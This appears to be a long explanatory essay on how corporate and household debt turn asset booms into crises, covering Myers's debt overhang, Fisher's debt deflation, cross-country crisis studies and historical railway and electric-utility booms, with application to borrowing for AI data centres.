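A company can keep up with its debt payments and still stop investing. Suppose it owes $100 million, due in three years, and its plants, worth $130 million in the boom, would now sell for $60 million. It could build a production line for $20 million that would certainly be worth $30 million. If the shareholders paid for the line, the company would be worth $90 million, but the lenders would have a claim on all of it. The shareholders would get nothing for their $20 million, so they don't build the line. A new lender would also refuse to fund it, because the existing lenders would be repaid first.

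Debt overhang occurs when a company's existing debt stops it from making worthwhile investments. The economist Stewart Myers explained the problem in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1976) with the example of a company whose only asset is the chance to invest. If the company has no debt, its shareholders invest whenever the project's value, V, is more than its cost, I. If it owes P after the project is complete, they invest only when V is more than I + P. They therefore turn down every project worth between I and I + P, although it would have made shareholders and lenders together better off. Myers also counted maintenance, advertising, research and staff training as investment, so debt overhang can weaken a company's existing business as well as stop it growing.

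The lenders could solve the problem by giving up part of what they are owed. If they cut the debt from $100 million to $65 million, the shareholders can invest $20 million and end up with $25 million, and the lenders get $65 million instead of $60 million. But a company may have hundreds of bondholders, and each would rather let the others take the loss. Myers also considered a clause requiring a company to take on every worthwhile project, but wrote that "no sane lawyer" would try to draft one. Shareholders have limited liability, so nobody can make them put in more money, and because the managers make the estimates, lenders cannot prove that a project was worthwhile.

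Myers's argument implies that a company whose value lies mostly in future projects can support less debt than one of equal value whose plants are already running. This matters for technology companies because investors often value them for what they have yet to build.

The overhang disappears if the debt falls due before the company has to decide. The lenders then take over and build the line, because they will keep the whole gain. Myers assumed here that bankruptcy costs nothing. In practice bankruptcy is slow and expensive, so a company that avoids long-term debt escapes the overhang but risks being unable to refinance.

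### Fisher's debt deflation

Irving Fisher, an American economist who lost a fortune on shares bought with borrowed money, explained the Great Depression by the effect of debt on prices in general. Fisher, in *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), set out a chain of nine links that starts when an economy has too much debt:

1. Worried borrowers or lenders want debts repaid, and borrowers sell goods and assets to raise the money.
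2. When borrowers repay bank loans, the deposits that banks created by lending disappear, and the remaining money changes hands more slowly.
3. With less money being spent, prices fall.
4. Businesses lose net worth, because their assets shrink in dollars and their debts do not, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall.
6. Companies that are losing money cut production, trade and jobs.
7. People become pessimistic.
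8. They hoard money, and spending slows again.
9. Interest rates fall in money terms but rise in real terms, which means after allowing for the change in prices. A borrower who pays 3 per cent while prices fall by 10 per cent a year bears a real rate of about 14 per cent.

Fisher warned that events do not follow this order exactly, because each link acts on several others. For example, the interest rate on safe loans falls early in a slump while the rate on risky loans rises, much as the financial accelerator implies.

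The chain becomes a spiral if prices fall faster than people pay off their debts. If borrowers repay 10 per cent of what they owe while prices drop by 15 per cent, the remaining debt is worth about 6 per cent more in goods than the original debt was. Fisher wrote that "the more the debtors pay, the more they owe." He estimated that Americans had reduced their debts by about 20 per cent between 1929 and March 1933, but a dollar bought 75 per cent more, so the real debt had grown by 40 per cent (0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4). If the initial debts are smaller, people repay faster than prices fall and the slump corrects itself.

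This paradox occurs only when prices fall generally, along with wages and company revenues, because borrowers repay their debts from that income. Inflation has the opposite effect, and at 3 per cent a year it cuts the real value of a fixed debt by about a quarter in ten years. Widespread deflation has been rare since the 1930s, with Japan the main exception among rich countries.

A fall in asset prices is enough to cause forced selling, tighter lending and debt overhang. The investor with $80 million of debt has to sell $40 million of assets whether consumer prices are rising or falling. Fisher thought that heavy debt would cause a much milder slump without general deflation, but the recession of 2007–09 suggests he was too optimistic. US consumer prices barely fell, but house prices fell by more than a quarter from their peak, and the recession was the worst since the 1930s.

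Deflation can also happen within one industry. A company that borrowed to build fibre lines repays its lenders by selling bandwidth, and one that borrowed to build data centres repays them by selling computing power. If the price of what it sells halves, the company has to sell twice as much to cover the same debt, even if consumer prices in general stay the same. Its rivals have debts too, so they may cut prices to fill their capacity and raise cash, which makes all their debts harder to repay.

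Falling prices shift wealth from debtors to creditors, but they can still reduce total spending. This is partly because debtors usually borrowed in order to spend, and they cut back by more than creditors increase their spending. When deflation is severe, many debtors also default, so the creditors become poorer as well. If the creditors are banks, they then lend less to everyone. Economists long paid little attention to Fisher's theory because they expected creditors' gains to offset debtors' losses.

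### When the loan falls due in a bad year

A company can fail even though its assets are worth more than its debts. Suppose a plant will earn $12 million a year for 12 years, and its owners owe $60 million. When investors want a return of 8 per cent, the plant is worth about $90 million. If lenders advance up to 70 per cent of that, the owners can borrow $63 million and replace the old loan. In a panic, investors want 14 per cent, and the plant is worth $68 million. It still earns $12 million a year and is worth more than the debt, but 70 per cent of its value is now $47.5 million. Owners whose loan falls due that year are $12.5 million short. If the loan had fallen due two years earlier or later, they might have replaced it without trouble.

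The owners could look for new shareholders. If these investors paid in the missing $12.5 million, the company would have equity of about $20 million, so they could make a good profit. But they would have to check the plant's prospects within a few weeks, at a time when many companies with bad plants are making the same claims. The present owners may also hold out for better terms until it is too late.

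Lenders can cause the failure by expecting it. Suppose the $60 million is six loans of $10 million, all due in the same month, and the company has $10 million in cash. If one lender refuses to renew, the company can pay. If two refuse, it defaults, and the lenders who renewed have to wait for a bankruptcy court. Each lender therefore has reason to refuse if it thinks another will, even if all six believe the plant is sound. A bank that is selling assets to reduce its own leverage will also turn down good borrowers.

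The dates of repayment can matter as much as the size of the debt. If the owners had been hedge borrowers, repaying $6 million a year, they would have owed $10.8 million in the first year, including interest at 8 per cent. They could have paid it from the plant's $12 million without needing anyone's approval in the panic. Fisher argued in 1933 that debts due at once are harder on borrowers than debts due years later, and that debts the lender can call in at any time are the hardest. He proposed measuring a country's debt burden by the payments due within the current year instead of by the total.

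A default also affects companies that have no debt due yet. The defaulting company's lenders sell its plant for what it will bring in a bad market, and other lenders then use that price to value similar plants. The owners of those plants may have trouble refinancing when their own loans fall due.

### Losses without debt, and what central banks can do

Shareholders who never borrowed also spend less when they lose money. If households cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $10 trillion fall in the value of their shares reduces spending by $300 billion, or about 1 per cent of US output. Companies that had been issuing shares at high prices to pay for new plants lose a cheap source of money. People who own no shares may read the news and put off buying a car. A large enough crash could therefore cause a recession even if nobody defaulted.

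Fisher doubted that such effects do much harm on their own, and thought over-confidence was seldom dangerous unless it led people into debt. But Fisher called the theory a "creed" and stated it without proof. A better reason to stress debt is that a shareholder without a loan can wait for prices to recover. Lower spending reduces profits, which can push share prices down again, but no contract forces that shareholder to sell when prices are lowest.

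Central banks can interrupt most of these processes. They can stop a fire sale by buying the assets or by lending against them so that the owners don't need to sell. Lower interest rates raise the value of collateral and reduce the interest on floating-rate loans. In March 2020, when companies were struggling to refinance, the US Federal Reserve promised to buy their bonds.

Fisher believed that a central bank could always end a debt deflation by raising prices back to the level they were at when people borrowed. He cited Sweden, which had kept its price level within 2 per cent of a target for nearly two years, and the US, where the economy had begun to recover as soon as President Roosevelt set out to raise prices in March 1933. The American case is less clear than Fisher thought, because Roosevelt also closed and reopened the banks that month. Kiyotaki and Moore's model does not include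 money, but they noted that unexpected inflation would help borrowers in the same way, by reducing the real value of their debts.

Debt overhang is harder for a central bank to fix. The company with the unbuilt production line would still owe $100 million even if interest rates fell to zero, and it needs its lenders or a bankruptcy court to reduce the debt. A central bank fighting inflation may also be unwilling to cut rates or buy assets when borrowers need it to.

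A loan also cannot replace income that never arrives. If the plant that earns $12 million a year cannot refinance in a panic, a central bank can help keep it going at little risk, because the plant will repay the money. If the plant earns only $3 million a year, it is worth about $23 million, discounted at 8 per cent, and someone has to bear the loss on its $60 million debt.

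## Evidence on which bubbles do lasting damage

A typical rich country has a financial crisis only about once every 25 years, too rarely for its history alone to show which booms cause lasting harm. Economists have therefore combined the records of many countries, some going back to 1870. They broadly agree that housing bubbles fed by household debt have done great damage, but they disagree about business debt, the kind used to build railways, fibre lines and data centres.

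### Bank lending before financial crises

Schularick and Taylor (2012), in *Credit Booms Gone Bust*, collected yearly figures on bank lending in 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2008. In their simplest model, the probability p that a crisis begins in a given year depends on how fast bank loans, adjusted for inflation, grew in each of the five years before:

p = a + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + b₃g₃ + b₄g₄ + b₅g₅

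Here g₁ is loan growth one year earlier, g₂ two years earlier, and so on. The five b coefficients add up to about 0.40. If loans grow 7 percentage points a year faster than usual for five years, the probability of a crisis rises by 0.40 × 7, or 2.8 percentage points. Those 7 points are one standard deviation, a typical departure from the average. Crises began in just under 4 per cent of the years in the sample, so a lending boom of this size raised the yearly risk to nearly 7 per cent. Money supply growth predicted crises much less well.

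Schularick and Taylor's preferred model uses lending growth to predict financial crises. Given a randomly chosen crisis year and a randomly chosen quiet year, it assigns a higher risk to the crisis year 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they tested it on the years after 1983, using only data from before each forecast, the figure was 65 per cent. Lending booms are therefore a real warning, but many of them end without a crisis.

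Financial crises since 1945 have hurt output and investment at least as much as earlier ones, even without the fall in prices central to Fisher's theory of debt deflation. Before the Second World War, the general price level fell about 9 per cent below its trend in the years after a crisis. Since the war it has not fallen below trend, because central banks have acted much more forcefully. Yet output still ended up about 8 per cent below trend and investment about 25 per cent below. Schularick and Taylor suggest that banks have grown so large relative to the economy that a crisis would now do even more harm if central banks did not intervene.

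### Share bubbles and housing bubbles

*Leveraged bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) added share and house prices to the lending data, for 17 countries from 1870 to 2013. It counted a bubble when a country's share or house prices, after inflation, rose more than one standard deviation above their smoothed trend and later fell by more than 15 per cent within three years. This rule identifies bubbles in American shares in 1927–29 and 1998–2000, Japanese shares in 1987–90 and American houses in 2005–07. It leaves out every boom that did not end in a large fall, so the study can show what a burst bubble does to the economy, but not how likely a boom is to burst.

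*Bubbles for Fama*, by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, identifies 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry at least doubled within two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of these cases the shares then crashed, falling by at least 40 per cent. As Fama would expect, the average return after such a rise was not unusually low, but crashes were far more common than in normal times. An investor who sold after every such rise would have avoided the 21 crashes but also sold out of 19 booms that continued or levelled off.

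In the countries Jordà and colleagues studied, recessions since the Second World War involved a financial crisis more often after bubbles that included housing than after bubbles in shares alone. Of the 88 recessions, 37 followed a bubble in shares alone, and 7 of those (19 per cent) involved a crisis. Another 18 followed bubbles in both shares and houses, and 11 of those (61 per cent) involved a crisis. Only 7 followed a bubble in housing alone, and 3 of those involved a crisis. The remaining 26 followed no bubble, and 2 of those involved a crisis.

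Jordà and colleagues then compared how well economies recovered after bubbles with fast growth in bank lending and after those with slow growth. Five years after the start of a recession without a bubble, GDP per person was typically 7 or 8 per cent higher than at the start. The table shows how many percentage points GDP per person fell short of that path after recessions with bubbles, allowing for inflation, interest rates and other conditions when the recession began.

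| Bubble before the recession | 1870–2013 | 1948–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow growth in lending | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Shares, fast growth in lending | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Houses, slow growth in lending | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Houses, fast growth in lending | 8.5 | 7.5 |

After a housing bubble with fast lending growth, people were on average about as rich as they had been five years earlier. The results for share bubbles are much weaker. Since 1948, the shortfall after a share bubble is not statistically distinguishable from zero, with or without fast lending growth, and the difference between the two cases is well within the margin of error. Share bubbles did more damage in the full period, which includes the Great Depression. Although the study's title is about leverage, its evidence that housing bubbles are worse than share bubbles is stronger than its evidence that credit makes share bubbles worse.

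The lending figures also cover all bank loans to households and companies. A "leveraged" share bubble in this study may therefore be one in which banks were making many mortgage loans while share prices soared. The figures leave out bonds, including those a company sold to build a factory. The table is therefore only an indirect comparison of bubbles financed by debt with bubbles financed by shareholders.

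### When share prices and business debt rise together

Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) made a more direct comparison in *Predictable Financial Crises* by matching share prices with business debt, including bonds. They used data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016 and counted a crisis when bank shares fell by more than 30 per cent and many banks failed, or when there was a run on the banks. For each country and year, they measured how much business debt had grown relative to GDP and how much share prices had risen after inflation over the previous three years. The table shows how often a crisis began within the next three years.

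| Business debt relative to GDP | Shares in the lowest third | Shares in the middle third | Shares in the highest third (up more than about 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth (down more than 2.8 points) | 4% | 4% | 12% |
| Middle fifth | 4% | 8% | 11% |
| Highest fifth (up more than 9 points) | 19% | 19% | 45% |

A share boom without much new business debt was followed by a crisis about 11 per cent of the time, and a debt boom without a share boom 19 per cent of the time. When the two came together, which Greenwood and colleagues call the "red zone", a crisis followed 45 per cent of the time. For households, fast growth in both debt and house prices was followed by a crisis 37 per cent of the time. Crises were often slow to arrive, and only 13 per cent of the red-zone years for business had one in the following year.

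Only about 6 per cent of the observations, or some 75 country-years, fall in the business red zone. They are not independent, because countries tend to stay in the zone for several years and many enter it together. In 2007 a third of the countries in the sample were in it. Greenwood and colleagues found similar results when they ended the analysis before 2008, left out developing countries or used other lists of crises, so the pattern does not depend on the 2008 crash. But the true figure could be well below or above 45 per cent. More than a third of all crises began without either kind of red zone in the previous three years.

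### Household debt and later growth

Damage to banks is only one way debt can hurt an economy. In *Household Debt and Business Cycles Worldwide*, Mian, Sufi and Verner (2016) studied economic growth in 30 countries from 1960 to 2012, in good years as well as bad. When household debt had risen by 6.2 percentage points of GDP over three years (one standard deviation), for example from 60 to about 66 per cent, output typically grew by a total of 2.1 percentage points less over the next three years. The relation was negative in 24 of the 30 countries, and it held in the data from before 2000.

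This is a correlation, and slow growth might have some other cause. But Mian and colleagues found that low mortgage spreads came before the rise in household debt and slow growth came after it, which suggests that lenders had become too generous. If families had borrowed more because they expected to earn more, growth should have sped up afterwards, and their demand for loans should have pushed spreads up. If they had borrowed because they saw bad times coming, professional forecasters should have seen them too, but the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund and the OECD did not become gloomier after household debt rose, and they turned out to be too optimistic.

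Mian and colleagues ran the same test on business debt, including bonds and loans from non-bank lenders as well as bank loans, and found no relation with later growth. They also found that household debt booms mostly paid for consumption. Business debt more often pays for plants and equipment, which can still be productive after the boom ends.

### Why business debt has often done less harm

In *Zombies at Large* (2021), Jordà, Kornejew and colleagues examined this difference over a much longer period. They assembled business debt figures for 17 rich countries since the nineteenth century, including corporate bonds and other non-bank credit where records were available, and used them to study 150 recessions. For each recession, they measured how much business and household debt had grown relative to GDP in the five years before it, and how GDP per person changed in the five years after it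 began. They controlled for earlier growth, inflation, investment and interest rates.

In an average cycle, GDP per person was 3.9 per cent above its old peak after five years. An extra 10 points of household debt was associated with GDP per person 4.2 points lower at that stage, which cancels the whole gain, while the same increase in business debt was associated with GDP per person 0.4 points higher. Allowing for the margin of error, the business estimate ranges from roughly 0.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so the data rule out a large average effect. Business debt also made no visible difference to the worst fifth of recessions, to recessions that came with a financial crisis, or to business investment.

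This seems to contradict Myers's account of debt overhang, in which indebted companies pass up good projects. *Zombies at Large* offers an explanation that fits his account. A struggling company's owners and lenders both gain from a deal to cut its debt. If the company is beyond saving, the lenders sell its plant to someone who can use it, and the owners' other wealth is safe. By contrast, a family whose income has fallen still owes the full mortgage. The family may spend less for years, and no single bank has much reason to reduce the family's debt for the sake of the whole economy.

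If this is right, business debt should do more harm where bankruptcy is slow and expensive. Jordà and colleagues tested this on 65 recessions since 1978. They ranked countries' bankruptcy systems from 1 to 10, using an index of lenders' legal rights up to 2003 and then a World Bank survey in which lawyers and judges estimated how much of its money a lender would recover in a standard case. Recessions after business debt booms were like any other in countries with the best systems, but in those with the worst, investment collapsed and the recovery was nearly as weak as after a household debt boom. Banks in countries with poor systems may also keep lending to hopeless "zombie" companies to avoid admitting a loss, which makes it harder for healthier rivals to grow.

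A country may reform its bankruptcy law because of a slump, which would confuse cause and effect. Jordà and colleagues therefore used the older split between common law, which England developed and its colonies inherited, and the civil law of continental Europe. Common-law courts tend to settle bankruptcies with fewer appeals. The result held, and the gap between good and bad systems widened. But only four of the 17 countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia) have a common-law tradition, and they differ from the others in many ways besides their bankruptcy courts. For instance, workers there may move more easily from failing companies to growing ones. The test makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

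### The case that corporate debt is dangerous

Ivashina, Kalemli-Özcan and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate Debt, Boom-Bust Cycles, and Financial Crises*, reached a more negative view of business debt. Their data cover 115 rich and developing economies from 1940 to 2014, with 87 financial crises. Companies accounted for about two-thirds of the growth in credit in the three years before these crises. In the 23 crises with figures on bad loans, companies accounted for three-quarters of the unpaid loans. The American crisis of 2007, which has shaped much of what economists now believe about debt, was the outlier, because households accounted for a larger share of defaults than in any other crisis in the group.

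Businesses borrow heavily in ordinary times too, so their large share of the bad loans does not prove that they caused the crises. The statistical tests are more informative. Growth in business debt predicted crises about as well as growth in household debt, and Ivashina and colleagues report that it still did so after they accounted for household debt. Recoveries were also slower after business debt booms. At a conference in May 2025, Chi (2025) contrasted the paper with earlier studies that gave business debt a limited role.

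Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measures. *Zombies at Large* starts from the beginning of a recession, so it would miss the harm if business debt made recessions more frequent. Mian and colleagues included years without recessions and still found no link between business debt and growth, but their estimate is an average over all the years when business debt rose. If one business debt boom in ten ends in disaster and the other nine pay for useful plants, average growth may hardly change even though the risk of a crisis rises.

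Greenwood and colleagues' data fit this reading. A one-standard-deviation rise in business debt by itself added only 3.4 percentage points to the chance of a crisis within three years, compared with 9.2 points for household debt. The risk became large only when business debt had grown very fast and share prices had soared. A test that treats every extra point of business debt alike would mostly miss this. The mix of countries explains less, because both Ivashina's and Greenwood's groups found much the same pattern in rich countries as in the full sample.

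The definition of a crisis also matters, because all of these crises are failures of the financial system, and banks held most of the loans in Ivashina and colleagues' data. Losses on business debt can bring down a bank, whereas bonds spread the losses among pension funds, insurers and other investors, most of whom cannot suffer a run. *Zombies at Large* cites a study of 150 years of American corporate bonds by Kay Giesecke and colleagues, which found that waves of defaults were only weakly connected with recessions. This is probably the closest evidence on a technology boom financed by bonds, although it covers a single country.

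### Which industries do the borrowing

Which industry borrows also seems to matter. According to Ivashina and colleagues, Karsten Müller and Emil Verner, who built the original version of the credit data, found that the credit booms that ended badly were mostly booms in lending to industries that sell only at home, such as construction. Lending to industries that can sell abroad, such as manufacturing, was associated with faster growth. An exporter that builds too much capacity can look for buyers in other countries, but a developer that builds too many shops depends on local customers, whose incomes the building boom may have raised.

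Ivashina and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked at collateral. When lending to companies in industries that borrow against property grew by one standard deviation over three years, the chance of a crisis in the following three years rose by 3.7 percentage points. Property is risky collateral in a boom because its price rises with the lending, as in Kiyotaki and Moore's model. The measure is rough because it rests on figures from five countries. In those countries, property typically secured 84 per cent of loans to construction and real-estate companies and 29 per cent of loans to transport and communications companies. In the United States the shares were 6 and 4 per cent, perhaps because American lenders more often lend against a company's earnings.

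Data centres do not fit neatly into either group. Their buildings and power connections are in one place, and a bank may record a loan for one as a property loan. But they can sell computing power to customers in other countries, which makes them more like factories. Their most expensive contents are AI chips, whose resale price depends on demand for AI, so the collateral could lose value just when the borrower runs into trouble. Ivashina and colleagues had no data on such equipment, but they think their results may also apply to other collateral whose value follows the economic cycle, such as inventories.

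They also found that crises were more likely when credit grew much faster in some industries than in others, regardless of how much total credit grew. A one-standard-deviation increase in this unevenness added 3.6 percentage points to the chance of a crisis. Credit growth in the United States has been uneven in this way, with AI borrowing far outpacing other business borrowing.

### What the record implies for a boom on corporate debt

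All of these estimates rest on few events. Since the Second World War, the countries in *Leveraged bubbles* had 23 recessions with a financial crisis, and only seven of those followed a bubble in shares alone. None of the studies can show what would have happened without the debt. Lenders and investors tend to become optimistic together, so some of the harm that seems to come from debt may come from mistaken optimism.

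Schularick and Taylor counted only bank loans, as did *Leveraged bubbles*, whereas much of the money for AI data centres now comes from bonds and private credit funds. Among the studies that did count bonds, Mian and colleagues and *Zombies at Large* found little harm from business debt on average, while Greenwood and colleagues found a high risk of crisis when debt and share prices boomed together. Banks can still lose money when funds do the lending, because the funds may themselves borrow from banks. Ivashina and colleagues found that fast growth in bank lending to non-bank financial companies, which then lend to businesses, also tended to come before crises.

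Greenwood and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the risk of a banking crisis in the United States. The $1.1 trillion of public debt outstanding for advanced computing in October 2026 is 3 to 4 per cent of annual US output. Even if companies had added all of it in the past three years, with nothing else changing, business debt would have risen by far less than the 9 points of GDP that mark a red zone. The overall ratio of business debt to GDP has been falling. Private loans would have to be larger than the public debt to close the gap. The United States is therefore in the upper rows of Greenwood and colleagues' table, where even a strong share boom was followed by a banking crisis within three years about one time in ten.

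If AI investment collapses, this record suggests the most likely result is heavy losses for shareholders and for lenders to the weaker companies, and perhaps a recession of ordinary depth. Since 1948, GDP per person five years after the start of a recession has been only about 1 to 1.5 points lower when there had been a share bubble, and the American bankruptcy system belongs to a legal tradition that has coped better with failed business debts. The outlook would be considerably worse if banks turned out to have lent heavily to the funds and companies behind the data centres, if total business debt began to grow by several points of GDP a year, or if house prices and mortgage lending were booming at the same time.

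## Railways and electric power: earlier booms built on debt

Britain tripled the length of its railways between 1843 and 1850. The American rail network more than doubled between 1860 and 1873, and in the 1920s American power companies brought electricity to most of the country's homes. Many investors in these networks lost their money, but the trains and power stations kept running. How far the losses spread depended largely on who owed money to whom.

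### Britain's railway mania

Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, and by 1843 about 2,000 miles of line connected most of the large English cities. Good harvests, low interest rates and rising railway dividends then started a boom. A railway company needed an act of Parliament to make landowners sell, and according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, Parliament approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) shows that construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, close to the whole budget of the national government and nearly 7 per cent of GDP. Private individuals provided almost all of the money.

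Few investors paid in full at the start. A buyer of a new £50 share put down a small deposit and promised to pay the rest in instalments, known as "calls", when the company needed money for building. In *Bubbles and Leverage*, Campbell (2010) collected the daily prices of every railway share listed in London from 1843 to 1850. At the end of 1845, the 186 new companies on the list had shares with a total face value of £158 million, on which investors had paid £15.6 million, enough to finish about 18 of the 186.

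The unpaid part of a share worked like a loan. Suppose a buyer has paid £5 on a £50 share. If investors expect the finished line to be worth £55 a share, the part-paid share sells for £10 and the buyer has doubled their money. If investors expect £45, the share is worth nothing, because its owner still owes £45. In 1845, new railway shares rose by an average of 107 per cent on their first day of trading, after allowing for movements in the rest of the railway market. Campbell estimates that the gain would have been about 7 per cent if buyers had paid in full.

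Companies could enforce the promise by suing the shareholder or starting to confiscate the share once a call was two months overdue. One railway had cancelled about a quarter of its shares for non-payment by 1843. Shareholders defaulted more often when the share was worth less than the call, so some treated payment as optional.

Share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, but most of the calls came between 1846 and 1848, when prices were already falling. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a share lost an average of 9.7 per cent, relative to other railway shares, in the week of a call. Over five weeks the loss was 4.7 per cent, so part of the fall was temporary. *The Economist* explained in 1848 that shareholders raised the cash by selling either the share being called or another one. Leverage causes the same kind of forced selling, although most of these sellers owed nothing to a bank.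 By October 1849 the main index of railway shares had fallen by 64 per cent.

A wider crisis came in the middle of this decline. According to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the harvest of 1846 failed in England and Ireland, and gold left the Bank of England to pay for imported food. A law of 1844 allowed the Bank to issue new notes only if gold or government debt backed them, so it cut its lending as its gold ran down. Grain prices then dropped on hopes of a better harvest, and more than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September 1847. Several banks closed in October. The panic eased once the government told the Bank it could ignore the law.

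A parliamentary committee listed railway spending among the causes of the 1847 crisis, since it had taken so much money out of other trades. Yet the immediate failures were mostly in the grain trade, and railway construction carried on almost undisturbed. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, says in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) that a bubble does limited harm when banks stay away from it, as they did in the 1840s. The events of 1847 only partly support this, because a country whose savers were struggling to pay calls on their railway shares was poorly placed to deal with a bad harvest.

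### Why the railways paid so little

Promoters had forecast profits of about 7 per cent a year on the cost of a new line, after running costs of 40 per cent of revenue. A line costing £100 therefore needed revenue of about £11.70. According to Odlyzko, lines actually cost about 50 per cent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 per cent lower than forecast, and running costs took half of it. A line planned at £100 would therefore have cost £150, taken in about £7.60 and kept £3.80 after running costs, a return of 2.5 per cent. Dividends across the industry fell to a similar level, from 7.0 per cent of paid-in capital in 1847 to 2.7 per cent at the end of 1850, according to *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015).

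New lines went to thinly populated districts or ran alongside old ones. Campbell and Turner modelled every station and route in the railway timetables of 1843 and 1850, then removed one stretch of track at a time to see whether passengers could still complete their journeys. The share of the 1843 stretches with no alternative route fell from 67 per cent in 1843 to 18 per cent in 1850. Companies built partly because they feared that a rival would take any route they left alone. Campbell and Turner conclude that a company that had not expanded would have faced even more competition, so managers may have acted sensibly even though the industry as a whole built too much.

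Some railways also committed fraud. George Hudson, the "Railway King", paid dividends out of new shareholders' money. But Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, argues that fraud only hid the poor returns for a while. The East Anglian Railway planned to spend about £8,800 a mile but spent £18,300, and its revenue per mile in 1855 was still a third below forecast.

Holders of ordinary shares bore most of the loss. Charlotte Brontë's shares were issued at £50, once reached £120, and stood at £20 in 1849. Investors in railway bonds, in shares with a fixed dividend, and in lines that larger companies had taken over mostly did well, because the larger companies had to pay them first. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner found very few naive investors in the records, and found that insiders' investments did no better than those of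 other experienced people.

Scholars disagree about whether railway share prices were irrational even at the peak. Campbell calculates that new railways needed to pay dividends of about 5.3 per cent to match other shares, when established lines were paying up to 7.2 per cent. Odlyzko answers that by mid-1846 anyone who added up the planned lines could see there would not be enough traffic for them all. Both can be right, since a price could be reasonable for one railway considered alone even if the same prices were unreasonable for all of them together.

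### The Panic of 1873

American railways relied more on bonds. During the Civil War the banker Jay Cooke had sold more than $1.6 billion of government bonds, many to people of modest means. From 1870 he used the same methods to sell bonds in the Northern Pacific, a planned line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast, much of it through country with few customers. When the bonds sold too slowly, his bank covered the gap with its depositors' money. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), one of his partners complained in 1872 that this was cruel to the depositors. That year a scandal at another railway, the Union Pacific, made railway bonds even harder to sell. Union Pacific insiders had inflated building costs through a shell company.

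Depositors could ask for their money at any time, but the bank could not sell its stake in a half-built railway. On 18 September 1873 it stopped paying depositors. Other banks then faced runs, some failed, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days. In the United States the railway boom had reached the banking system, which mostly had not happened in Britain.

Between 1873 and 1875, companies defaulted on 35.9 per cent of all American non-financial corporate bonds by value, in a market made up mainly of railway, canal and mining bonds. In the worst three years of the Great Depression, the figure was 12.9 per cent. *Corporate Bond Default Risk* (Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, 2010) uses financial newspapers of the time to identify the defaults.

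Smithsonian magazine's *How One Robber Baron’s Gamble on Railroads Brought Down His Bank* reports that 121 railways and 18,000 other businesses failed. Small bondholders lost their savings, and so did customers of the Freedman's Savings Bank, where many formerly enslaved people kept their money. Cooke's brother had lent that bank's funds to prop up the family firm.

Economic historians still disagree about how severe the following depression was. The official chronology of American recessions lists it as the longest on record, at 65 months, from October 1873 to March 1879. Some have re-estimated output industry by industry and find that production stopped falling in 1875. Prices fell for the rest of the decade, so sales and wages in dollars looked worse than physical output. Falling prices still hurt railways whose debts were fixed in dollars.

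Its causes are no more settled. One explanation is that railways and other industries had made too many bad investments and needed years to work off the debt. Another is that the government made things worse when President Grant vetoed a bill to issue more paper money in 1874 and Congress committed the country in 1875 to return to gold. Liberty Street Economics does not choose between them. The bond economists' own work gives evidence for a third factor, bank failures. Ilya Strebulaev, one of the four, described the 1870s to Stanford GSB (2011) as a collapse of the entire economy. But *Macroeconomic Effects of Corporate Default Crises*, by Giesecke, Longstaff and colleagues, finds that waves of bond defaults have done far less economic damage than banking crises. Since 1873 had both, the failed banks may have mattered more than the failed railways.

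### Insull and the holding companies

The share of American homes with electricity rose from about a third in 1920 to about two-thirds in 1930. Samuel Insull, once Thomas Edison's secretary, did as much as anyone to expand access. He built large, efficient power stations in Chicago, cut prices to win customers, and then bought small utilities in more than 30 states. He raised the money from the public through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies. By 1932 eight holding company groups controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity business.

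In a simplified pyramid, an operating company owns plants worth $100 million. It has sold $60 million of bonds at 5 per cent, $20 million of preferred shares at 6 per cent and $20 million of common shares. Preferred shares carry a fixed dividend, which the company may skip but must pay before common shareholders get anything. A holding company buys all the common shares, using $10 million of its own 6 per cent bonds, $5 million of 7 per cent preferred shares and $5 million of common shares. A second holding company buys the first one's common shares with $3 million of bonds, $1 million of preferred shares and $1 million of common shares, at the same rates. Whoever owns the second company's $1 million of common shares controls $100 million of plants.

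| Company | Interest and preferred dividends due | Left if the plants earn $6.0m | Left if they earn $5.4m | Left if they earn $4.8m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company | $4.20m | $1.80m | $1.20m | $0.60m |
| First holding company | $0.95m | $0.85m | $0.25m | $0.35m short |
| Top holding company | $0.25m | $0.60m | nothing | $0.25m short |

In a good year the top shareholders earn 60 per cent on their money. A 10 per cent fall in the plants' income leaves these shareholders with nothing. After a 20 per cent fall, the first holding company can only just pay its bondholders and skips its preferred dividend, so it passes nothing up. The top company cannot pay its interest and goes bankrupt, although the operating company has paid everyone it owes and still made a profit.

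The fall in the 1930s was about this large. American power companies generated about 14 per cent less electricity in 1932 than in 1929, while industrial production roughly halved. Insull had also borrowed from banks against shares. In 1930 his companies paid an investor, Cyrus Eaton, about $56 million, mostly borrowed, for a block of shares that threatened Insull's control. As share prices fell, the banks asked for more collateral until there was none left. In April 1932 they refused to renew a loan to Middle West Utilities, the main holding company, and the company collapsed.

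Insull's group had sold shares to hundreds of thousands of small investors, including its own customers and staff, and many of them lost nearly everything. Its Chicago operating company, Commonwealth Edison, remained solvent, kept the electricity on, and still supplies the city.

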